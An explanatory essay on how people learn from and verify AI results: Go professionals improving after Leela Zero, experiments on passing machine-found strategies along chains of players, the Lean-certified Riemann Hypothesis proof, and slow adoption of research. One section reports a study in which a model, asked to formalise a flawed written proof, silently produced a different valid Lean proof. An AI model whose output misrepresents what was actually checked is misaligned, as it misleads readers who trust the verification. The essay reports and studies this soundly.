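For 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, Go players could study a superhuman program's games but had little chance to use it to analyze positions of their own. DeepMind published games, including 50 that AlphaGo had played against itself, and professionals argued about the purpose of the strange moves. The free program Leela Zero came out on 25 October 2017. Developers built tools on it that let a player enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, how likely each was to win, and how the game might continue. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how the program would respond.

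Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this delay to ask whether seeing the moves was enough to learn from them. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, and measured how much each move lowered the player's winning probability compared with Leela Zero's choice. The average loss was 3.5 percentage points. It barely changed after AlphaGo's victory, but fell clearly after Leela Zero's release.

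Many other things happened in those years, so the study needed a comparison group. South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, so some professional players were confined to bases when the programs arrived, without powerful computers and with little time to study. They didn't improve, while players outside the military did.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), a longer version of the study, reports the difference for each period. Between AlphaGo and Leela Zero, players with access reduced their average loss by only 0.08 percentage points more than the players in the military did, which could easily be chance. After Leela Zero, the difference was 0.28 points, three times its standard error. Military service alone doesn't explain the later difference, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed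 no comparable decline.

The evidence that access to the programs helped is fairly strong, but the evidence that analysis helped and moves alone didn't is weaker. The two estimates differ by 0.20 points, with a margin of error of about 0.32 if we treat them as independent. The monthly trend among all the players with access also suggests that analysis made the difference, since it turns downward only after Leela Zero, but players might have needed 19 months to make sense of AlphaGo's moves.

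Leela Zero also gave players more examples and faster feedback. Fifty published games contain about 11,000 moves, whereas players could use Leela Zero to analyze as many positions as they liked, including ones they had just misplayed. Either change could have produced the gain without the winning probabilities. To test this, researchers could give two groups unlimited access to the program's moves and show only one group the probabilities and continuations.

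The tools showed players candidate moves, probabilities and likely continuations. Shin and colleagues describe this as revealing the program's "reasoning processes", but these were further outputs and didn't include the reasons a move was good. A professional had to work those out, which she could do because she already understood Go. A beginner would learn much less from the same display.

### Could they have memorised the openings?

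Professionals might have improved by memorising the openings a program played most often, which would have helped them little in new positions. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways with their 71 years of games.

First, they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still got better after 2016, which should not have happened if players were only copying. They also looked at moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's line, when a memorised sequence would be useless, and these had improved too.

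Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves that appeared in no earlier game in the collection.

These tests rule out the crudest kind of memorising, but some of the gain could still come from memorised local patterns. Go players can memorise a sequence for one corner of the board and use it even when the whole position is new. They can also memorise a move that KataGo ranks second, since the tools display several candidates. This would still be a kind of learning, much like the chess master's 50,000 patterns, as long as players know when each pattern fits the rest of the board.

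Using a program to judge moves could also mislead, because players who imitate a program's style might get better marks from a similar program without becoming harder for people to beat. But in the Korean games, winners' moves gave up less winning probability than losers' moves (3.43 points against 3.88), so the measure is at least somewhat related to winning.

Professional Go may also have been changing already. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "tension", which is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on each other, so that one move can affect several fights. They found that tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, started to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since.

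The rise in tension began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with the better Go programs that appeared around 2006, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were still weaker than top professionals, so it isn't obvious why professionals would have copied them, and players may have had other reasons to change. Tension measures style rather than the quality of moves, and quality stayed flat until 2016. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger. So the early rise is a reason to doubt that AlphaGo caused the whole change in style, but it does much less to explain why moves improved.

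### Who learned fastest?

Younger professionals improved much more than older ones in Choi and colleagues' data. If this age difference holds in other fields, the people who learn fastest from models may often be too junior to make the decisions.

The programs also changed who could get good teaching. Before them, the highest-ranked players had an advantage because they could discuss new strategies with each other. Now anyone with a suitable computer can study with a program stronger than any of them. Shin and colleagues point out that either weaker or stronger players could benefit more, because weaker players have more to gain but stronger players may understand more of what they see.

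Learning from the same programs may have the drawback of making players less diverse. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that knowledge advanced in professional Go between 2003 and 2021 while diversity fell. This is compatible with the rise in novelty if players abandon the old openings and then settle on the same new ones.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for the next two decades, so the periods before and after superhuman analysis are harder to separate in chess than in Go. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) mentions research suggesting that chess players' moves have also become more like the programs' moves. This is weaker evidence of learning than the Go results because there is no comparison group of players who lacked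 access to the programs. The experiment in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions tested learning more directly, but it had no comparison group either.

### How far behind are the players?

The best players are still nowhere near the programs. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a person rated 3,900 would score one win in about 1,600 games:

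1 / (1 + 10^((5,185 − 3,900)/400)) ≈ 0.0006

That number is only a rough guide because it comes from games between programs. Researchers can't measure such a high rating from games against people, who would lose every time. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 in 2017 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, and *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* notes that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later.

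Most of the remaining gap seems to lie in the middle of the game. The Korean professionals improved in their first 50 moves each but not in moves 51 to 140. By then, the stones interact in complicated ways and games look less alike. Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates rise steadily through the late middle of balanced games as fights accumulate, while computer players' error rates seem to stay low. People have learned to enter more complicated positions, but they still handle them less well than the programs do.

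A cheating case suggests how much faster players can improve their results by using a program directly than by learning from it. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online match against a leading player. Over her first 50 moves she gave up an average of 1.02 percentage points of winning probability per move, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. The improvement of 1.33 points in one afternoon was nearly five times the 0.28 points that other professionals gained from access to the programs over more than two years, though she would have lost it as soon as she stopped using the program. This was only one match, and the typical move improved much less than the average, so most of the difference came from avoiding bad mistakes.

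### When people pass a machine's strategy on

Professionals who learn from a program can keep using it. With microscope AI, a few people might learn a concept from the researchers who extracted it and then have to teach everybody else, so it matters whether they can pass it on accurately.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 177 people playing a planning game. Each person saw a network of six points connected by arrows, and had 15 seconds to choose a route of eight moves. Each arrow was worth between −100 and +140 points. Before choosing, the player watched the previous player's route through the same network, so that solutions could pass down a chain of eight players. In half of the 1,600 chains, the second player was an algorithm.

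People playing this game tend to avoid routes with a large early loss, even when a bigger gain follows. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite bias but kept its overall performance close to a person's. The player immediately after the algorithm did better, but the improvement quickly disappeared further down the chain. People copied a route less faithfully when it went against their dislike of losses.

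A second experiment had a more encouraging result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, recruited 1,155 people for a similar game with ten moves. A cautious player could collect 200 points per move, or 2,000 in all. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, for up to 7 × 400 − 150 = 2,650 points.

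The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. In five minutes of practice, a person could try six networks and a machine could try 1,000. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, copied each solution and then tried the same network themselves. Afterwards they had to solve new networks, so remembering a route wouldn't help.

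In the human-only populations, only one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, people kept the strategy through every later generation. In the other six, people learned it but did not pass it on all the way to the last generation. Across these 15 populations, between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation could also describe the strategy in writing. The learning was quick, since half of the participants finished the whole study in under 14 minutes.

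Having several learners per generation probably helped. Suppose each learner has a 40% chance of picking up the strategy from someone who knows it. A chain with one learner per generation would keep it through four generations only 0.4⁴ ≈ 3% of the time. With eight learners per generation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 98%, or 93% over four generations if learners always choose a teacher who knows the strategy. Only 60% of the real populations kept it, possibly because each learner saw just five of the eight possible teachers and could miss the only one who knew it.

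Learners also need to know who is worth copying. In the 2022 experiment, each learner had only one predecessor to copy, and the algorithm wasn't much better than a person. In the 2025 experiment, learners could compare the scores of five possible teachers, and 90% of the first learners unknowingly chose a machine. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated learners who chose their teachers at random, the machines' discoveries no longer spread and lasted. In medicine or science it can take years to find out whose method works best, so good concepts might spread less reliably than they did in this game.

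The benefit faded even when learners could choose. In the first generation of learners, people in the populations that started with machines scored 405 points more than those in the human-only populations, but by the fourth generation the gap was only 229 points. The strategy was easy to pass on, because it amounts to "accept losses early". In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help from machines. Strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for participants to learn and pass on.

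## How long does it take to check what a machine has found?

In Brinkmann and colleagues' game, players could tell from their scores which strategy worked before they understood it. A new claim in mathematics or medicine doesn't come with a score, so somebody has to verify it. If the only way to do that is to follow the argument, people can't check the claim faster than they can learn it.

Mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof, whether or not anyone understands it. In November 2026 this let them confirm a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics a day after its release, when nobody could explain how it worked. An AI model had helped to write the proof, but they could check this output without examining the model's internals.

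### A proof without a paper

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked this pattern to the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs where it equals zero. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from some "trivial" ones that mathematicians already understand. If it is true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

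On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. He posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to Understanding AI, this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Someone reading one line every five seconds would need about 24,000 hours, or 12 working years, to finish.

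A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the axioms, however strange the argument, so nobody has to read the proof to know whether it is valid.

### What the checks establish

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof that comes from an AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

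1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

People have to answer the question about meaning themselves, but they don't need to read 17 million lines to do it. Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the year before. So Alpöge and Claude couldn't have written a convenient version to suit their proof. In ordinary notation, the statement is:

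if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then Re(*s*) = ½

Members of the community read this statement and the definitions behind it by hand, and agreed that it was the classical hypothesis.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files without errors. Compiling them takes 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* on the Chinese technology site ITHome.

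Code can compile and still prove the wrong statement. An author might redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add the hypothesis itself as an axiom. Checkers therefore confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, using Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers launched in June 2026, and a second, independent tool. They also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and never used "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing step. As a further test, they combined the proof with earlier work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that mathematicians already knew was equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis.

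That left the possibility of a bug in the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Four independent kernels accepted the proof, one in 3 minutes and 15 seconds and another in just under 28 minutes. Two of the four come with a formal argument that they can't accept a false proof.

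On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Lean's default kernel was still checking the full proof on the morning of 22 November, as was the last stage of the official Comparator run, which Buzzard was waiting for. But no check had rejected anything, and Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

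Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market the day before the announcement, so it had an interest in good news. But anyone can download the files and run a kernel on them, so the checks don't depend on trusting Anthropic.

The certification covers slightly less than some headlines implied. Alpöge also claimed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name often used for a claim about many functions similar to zeta, but his Lean theorems cover only one family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Business Standard reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize for the original problem.

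Anyone who only needs to know that the Riemann Hypothesis is true can use it now. A mathematician whose theorem assumed the hypothesis can drop that assumption without learning anything about the proof. This is direct use of an AI model's output, but the mathematician has much better evidence than a chemist who synthesises a molecule because a model suggested it.

### When people did the checking

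Mathematicians used to take far longer than they do now to check difficult proofs. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After about four years, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all of the calculations. Hales and a team of colleagues turned the argument into a formal proof, finishing in 2014, 16 years after his announcement.

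Human checking can also fail to reach a verdict. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The proof took up hundreds of pages and used a theory he had developed largely alone. Number theorists had to learn the theory before they could check the proof, and few ever felt that they had learned it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki in 2018 and concluded that it had a serious gap, which he denied. A journal that Mochizuki edited published the proof in 2021, although he took no part in the decision, and many number theorists still didn't accept it.

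Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts that in 2020 Scholze asked the people who write formal proofs to check one of his own proofs, because nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure it was right. They took about half a year to confirm it, and most of the work was writing the formal version. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that turning one page of a textbook proof into code takes several days or weeks, even if all the necessary definitions are already in the computer.

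At one page per week, a person would need nearly 20 years to formalise a 1,000-page argument. AI models have removed most of that labour. By Alpöge's account, he and Claude worked on the Riemann Hypothesis from 6 October to 16 November, and the formal proof was ready to download four days later.

Checking a long proof that exists only in prose still takes a long time. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI over almost 12 years. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. These problems may not be fatal, since Masullo had already said that the draft needed corrections, and Conrad thought it was credible and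 had no major gaps. But they show that finding a fault can be much faster than confirming that there are none, because one real error is enough to show that a proof is incomplete, while confirming that this one is correct means checking all 940 pages.

### How long until somebody understands it?

When the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof, no person could explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge admitted that he hadn't mastered large parts of it. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert said that the note describing the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made the claim worth taking seriously. The argument is hard to follow partly because it covers so much. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people have learned all of that.

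In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. This objection has a practical side. David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden University, told Quanta Magazine that one of an author's traditional jobs is to answer other people's questions about the work. Physicists who wanted to build a TEA laser could phone someone who had made one work. Mathematicians stuck on Alpöge's proof can ask Claude, but they have to check its answers too.

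Nobody knows how long the proof would be on paper. Alpöge wrote in his note that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many people repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages but doesn't cite a source. ITHome estimated from the 250,000 figure that a later, shorter version of the proof would fill under 1,300 pages, so that estimate is based on the joke too. The number of lines of Lean is more reliable because anyone can count them.

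Alpöge also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage", and volunteers soon began trying to shorten it. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it, while the rest built the mathematics that the argument needed. Automatically deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use removed only about 8% of the code, and what was left wouldn't compile.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions made with Claude. Sernau said he expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across it, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. His compact version is about 230 times shorter than the original and takes an ordinary computer one or two hours to build. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished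 checking it the next day, and that his software found no errors.

By the end of November, there were several versions to choose from:

| Version | Length | State |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | Certified on 21 November |
| Sernau's readable Lean proof | About 300,000 lines | Passed computer checks |
| Sernau's compact Lean proof | About 76,000 lines | Passed computer checks |
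| Rubinstein's account of the ideas | 265 pages | Incomplete |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | No full independent review by people |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's exposition | 1,687 pages | No full independent review by people |

At five seconds a line, a person could now read the compact proof in about 106 hours. But a shorter proof can be harder to follow, so Sernau's team also made a version four times as long, with explanations and a guide. The three prose accounts are meant for people, though their authors relied heavily on AI to write them.

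The accounts already explain some of the main ideas. The Czech site Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein explains the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In the simplest example of how these properties conflict, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 must be zero.

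That idea takes a minute to grasp, but learning the proof well enough to use its methods on another problem will take far longer. At 15 to 20 pages a day, a rate within the range Thurston gave for specialists, reading the 1,155-page exposition would take 58 to 77 working days, and most readers would also have to learn some of the background. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

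On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof's method to another class of functions. Its formal proof compiles but assumes three theorems from the literature as extra axioms, and as of 30 November someone still had to confirm that it stated them correctly. So AI-assisted mathematics may extend a method before people have finished learning it, which would add to the concepts they have yet to learn.

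### Results that people digested faster

OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated results on 6 October, 377 by Quanta Magazine's count and 706 by Understanding AI's. The most important was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists had worked through the proof by 19 October, less than two weeks later.

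The proof's readers were unusually well prepared. The proof introduced no new concepts but combined well-known ideas in a surprising way, and it relied partly on techniques that two of the readers, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered. Because the readers already knew the ideas involved, two weeks is a poor guide to how long they would need for a concept new to everyone.

The other results also required the same experts' limited time. If each of 377 results took a team two weeks to check, one team would need 14 and a half years and 30 teams about six months. On 12 November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the strictest Lean checks on many of the results, although those checks require far less human work.

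In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, the company's first well-known result of the year. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, noted that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", so this result, too, relied partly on ideas mathematicians already knew.

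Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, makes the same kind of comparison by asking how well people have "digested" a result. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced results on the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. These results concern whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning some quantity such as its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Torres reports that Tao ranked the Euler result as the most digested, because it had a proof that people could read. The Navier–Stokes result, which had a readable but incomplete proof, came next, and the Riemann result, which existed only in Lean, came last.

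By this measure, the result with the most thorough certification was the least digested of the three.

### When the written proof differs from the checked one

Companies often release a written proof together with a formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that readers can be wrong to assume the computer has checked the written proof. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simple theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, together with a wrong proof claiming that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression is 1, but the factorisation gives −1.

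When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the proof, but a student who took this as a sign that the original written argument was correct would have learned a mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues then examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, which the company had announced in September. At one point, the written proof has to limit the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives, which measure how fast it changes. It does this with *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, *F*:

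written proof: size of *N*⁻¹*F*, up to *m* derivatives ≤ constant × size of *F*, up to *m* + 4 derivatives

Lean proof: size of *N*⁻¹*F*, up to *m* derivatives ≤ constant × size of *F*, up to *m* + 5 derivatives

(Here *N*⁻¹*F* is the function that gives *F* back when you apply a particular kind of derivative, *N*.)

The Lean result is weaker because it requires one more derivative of *F* to reach the same conclusion. Both proofs need an infinite series to have a finite sum. The written proof uses terms that shrink like 1/*k*³, while the Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which require the extra derivative. Elsewhere the mismatch is larger, and the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

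Lean still establishes the final theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. An extra derivative in one estimate may not matter much. But the Lean check isn't evidence that the written argument is right, so people who want to learn from it still have to review it in the usual way.

The Lean proof can differ from the written argument because the model succeeds whenever Lean accepts its proof. If the written argument contains an error, the easiest way to succeed is to replace that part. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to check the translation.

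Checking a translation is slow for people. Bastounis and colleagues say that comparing the two proofs by hand was highly time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to describe each of the two mismatches, although the researchers had told it which bound to look at. The researchers also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in all cases. That result concerns every possible text, so it doesn't show how often a translation of an ordinary paper will go wrong.

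The long expositions of the Riemann proof have the same problem. An AI model helped write them, and readers can't rely on the kernel to catch mistakes in the prose.

### Is it enough to know that something is true?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was an answer but not yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can understand, share and use to make progress. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas that made it work. AI models can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

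De Toffoli and Duede don't think understanding is enough on its own. An argument can contain a great idea and still be wrong, which was Jaffe and Quinn's complaint about incomplete proofs. De Toffoli and Duede cite the Kepler conjecture, where mathematicians had an intelligible proof and turned to a computer for certainty, while the Riemann case went in the opposite order.

People can use the Riemann Hypothesis to estimate how many primes lie below a certain number without understanding its proof, but they need that understanding if they hope to solve a different problem with the same method. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that a proof would require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between existing kinds. Certification establishes the theorem, but mathematicians have to study the proof to learn the new mathematics.

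Tao argues more broadly in *Math 2.0* (2026), the summary of a public lecture, that the current use of AI puts too much emphasis on solving open problems automatically. In the "Math 2.0" he would prefer, AI tools would help sustain the community of mathematicians and the role of mathematical understanding in guiding real-world applications. Getting a single answer quickly does mathematicians no harm, because they can study the certified proof later. But if answers arrive hundreds at a time, mathematicians may never read most of the proofs.

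Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of a text an AI wrote and, separately, how much of it they understand. If many contributors answer honestly, their answers could show how far understanding is falling behind. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose contributions from AI, and that the true share of papers with such contributions is probably much higher.

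### Subjects without a proof checker

Most of what people want to learn from AI models is not a theorem, so a proof checker can't verify it. Software comes closest, but code that compiles may still do the wrong thing. Developers can run tests, but tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so developers also read each other's code. If a model wrote 10,000 lines a day and a developer could review 300 lines an hour, she would need about 33 hours, or roughly four working days, to review one day's output.

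Formal proof could also help here. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that software works as intended. But to prove that a program is correct, somebody first has to write down exactly what it should do. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians had agreed on it for more than a century. The requirements for a hospital's booking system might fill hundreds of pages, and the staff may disagree about them.

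Scientific journals send each paper to referees, who usually spend a few hours on it, though authors may wait months for a decision. Referees judge the methods and reasoning but seldom repeat the experiment. When doctors want a more reliable answer, a team may carry out a systematic review, finding and assessing every relevant study on a question. This often takes more than a year. AI models could shorten the review by doing much of the searching and reading, but they can't supply the result of a study that nobody has done.

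For many claims, the slowest part of verification is waiting for the outcome. The pathologists in Monza could judge old slides within months because the hospital already knew which patients had died in the following four years. Testing the tumour adipose feature on new patients over the same period would have meant waiting four years after the last patient joined. A larger study would give a more precise answer but wouldn't shorten that wait.

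In the meantime, people can ask several AI models to look for mistakes, as Masullo's readers did. If each model catches 80% of serious errors and three models miss errors independently, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of those errors will get past all three. But if the models share blind spots because their training data was similar, they could all miss the same 20%, and adding more models wouldn't help. The people who checked the Riemann proof reduced a similar risk by using kernels that different programmers had written in different languages. For a claim about patients, the nearest equivalent is data from another hospital, which takes much longer to get.

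## How long does a finding take to reach practice?

After people have checked a finding, somebody still has to put it to use. The usual estimate in medicine is that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Human learning is a serious limit on what people can get from AI models if doctors spend most of that time learning what researchers have found. But if most of it goes on trials, approvals and equipment, a treatment that a model recommends directly will face nearly the same wait. The evidence comes from ordinary research and inventions, not from studies of AI models, but a finding from a model would have to pass through many of the same stages.

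### Where the 17 years comes from

In 2000, Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, looked at nine procedures that doctors were supposed to be using, such as flu vaccination and mammography. They divided each procedure's current rate of use by the number of years since its landmark trial. Mammography, for example, had a landmark trial in 1982 and had reached 70.4% about 15 years later, a gain of 4.7 percentage points a year. The average for all nine was 3.2 points a year, so a typical procedure would reach half of the patients who should get it in:

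50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years

The first year or so of the 17 goes to steps such as peer review and publication. Evidence then needs at least 6.3 years to get into reviews and textbooks, according to earlier studies, which leaves 9.3 years for doctors to act on it.

The procedures vary widely around this average. At their individual rates of adoption, cholesterol screening would reach 50% use in about eight and a half years, while thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve the blood clots that cause heart attacks, would take 45 years. Averaging the nine procedures' individual times gives about 20 years. The 15.6-year figure is lower because it comes from averaging their speeds, which gives more weight to the fast procedures. The method also assumes that use starts at zero and rises at a constant rate. Balas and Boren themselves asked whether 50% is high enough to count as success.

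The figure still spread quickly. A year later, the National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) cited it for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" and called that lag unnecessarily long.

In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. Some papers measured the time from ethical approval to publication, others from publication to a guideline, and others from making a chemical to getting it approved. Only one paper followed a finding all the way into use.

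Two other sources had arrived at 17 years, but for different things. One traced advances in the care of newborn babies through four generations of citations, which spanned 13 to 21 years. The other gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suspect that the estimates agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories don't go back far enough to reveal much longer delays.

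Morris and colleagues also object that Balas and Boren added together studies of separate stages. They calculate that the total could rise from 17 years to 23, because one of these studies put the delay before experts recommend a treatment at 6 to 13 years. This calculation seems to be mistaken, because Balas and Boren got their 9.3 years by subtraction. If evidence took 13 years to reach the textbooks, doctors would have only two or three of the 15.6 years left to act on it, and the total would stay the same.

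### Longer journeys

The delay is longer when measured from an earlier starting point. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) traced medical interventions described in papers with over 1,000 citations back to the first published description of each. According to Morris and colleagues' summary, the median time from that description to the highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of cases took between 14 and 44 years. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* argues that delays like these have little to do with the quality of the science.

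The 24-year figure covers only findings that reached practice, and most promising findings don't. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, an earlier study by the same group, tracked what became of promising laboratory findings. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using only one of those extensively. A finding that hadn't led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to do so.

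Delays outside medicine are about as long. *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990) compared the growth of academic science with the productivity of manufacturing industries and found that research took roughly 20 years to affect productivity in the industries that used it. Academic technology took about 10 years, and science that reached an industry through other industries took about 30. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* found a shorter delay between research and invention, with scientific papers first cited in a patent an average of 10 years after publication.

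Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, asked how long whole countries take to adopt a technology. They used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average delay of 45 years after invention. Records often don't say when a technology first arrived in a country, so economists estimate the date from the shape of its growth. In a simplified form, the model is:

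log of use = constant + trend + *b* × ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *t* is the current year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the delay before the technology arrives. Use grows very fast just after arrival and then levels off towards the trend. If electricity use is still climbing steeply in one country when it has levelled off in another, the model implies that electricity arrived later in the first.

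The 45-year figure includes countries that were too poor to build railways or power stations, so it would be a bad guide to how long people need to understand a new idea.

### A new seed in Iowa

Hybrid corn is a more useful case because farmers had very little to learn. Plant breeders made the seed by crossing inbred lines, but a farmer could plant it without knowing any genetics. Farmers could apply this scientific result directly, and adoption still took years.

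Donald Jones developed the key breeding method for hybrid corn in 1917 and 1918, and Henry Wallace began to sell hybrid seed in 1925. Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, say that the seed left the experimental stage in about 1927 and that nearly all Iowa farmers were using it a little over 10 years later. They considered this extremely fast compared with other farming improvements. Gross had set out to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction about their decisions, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

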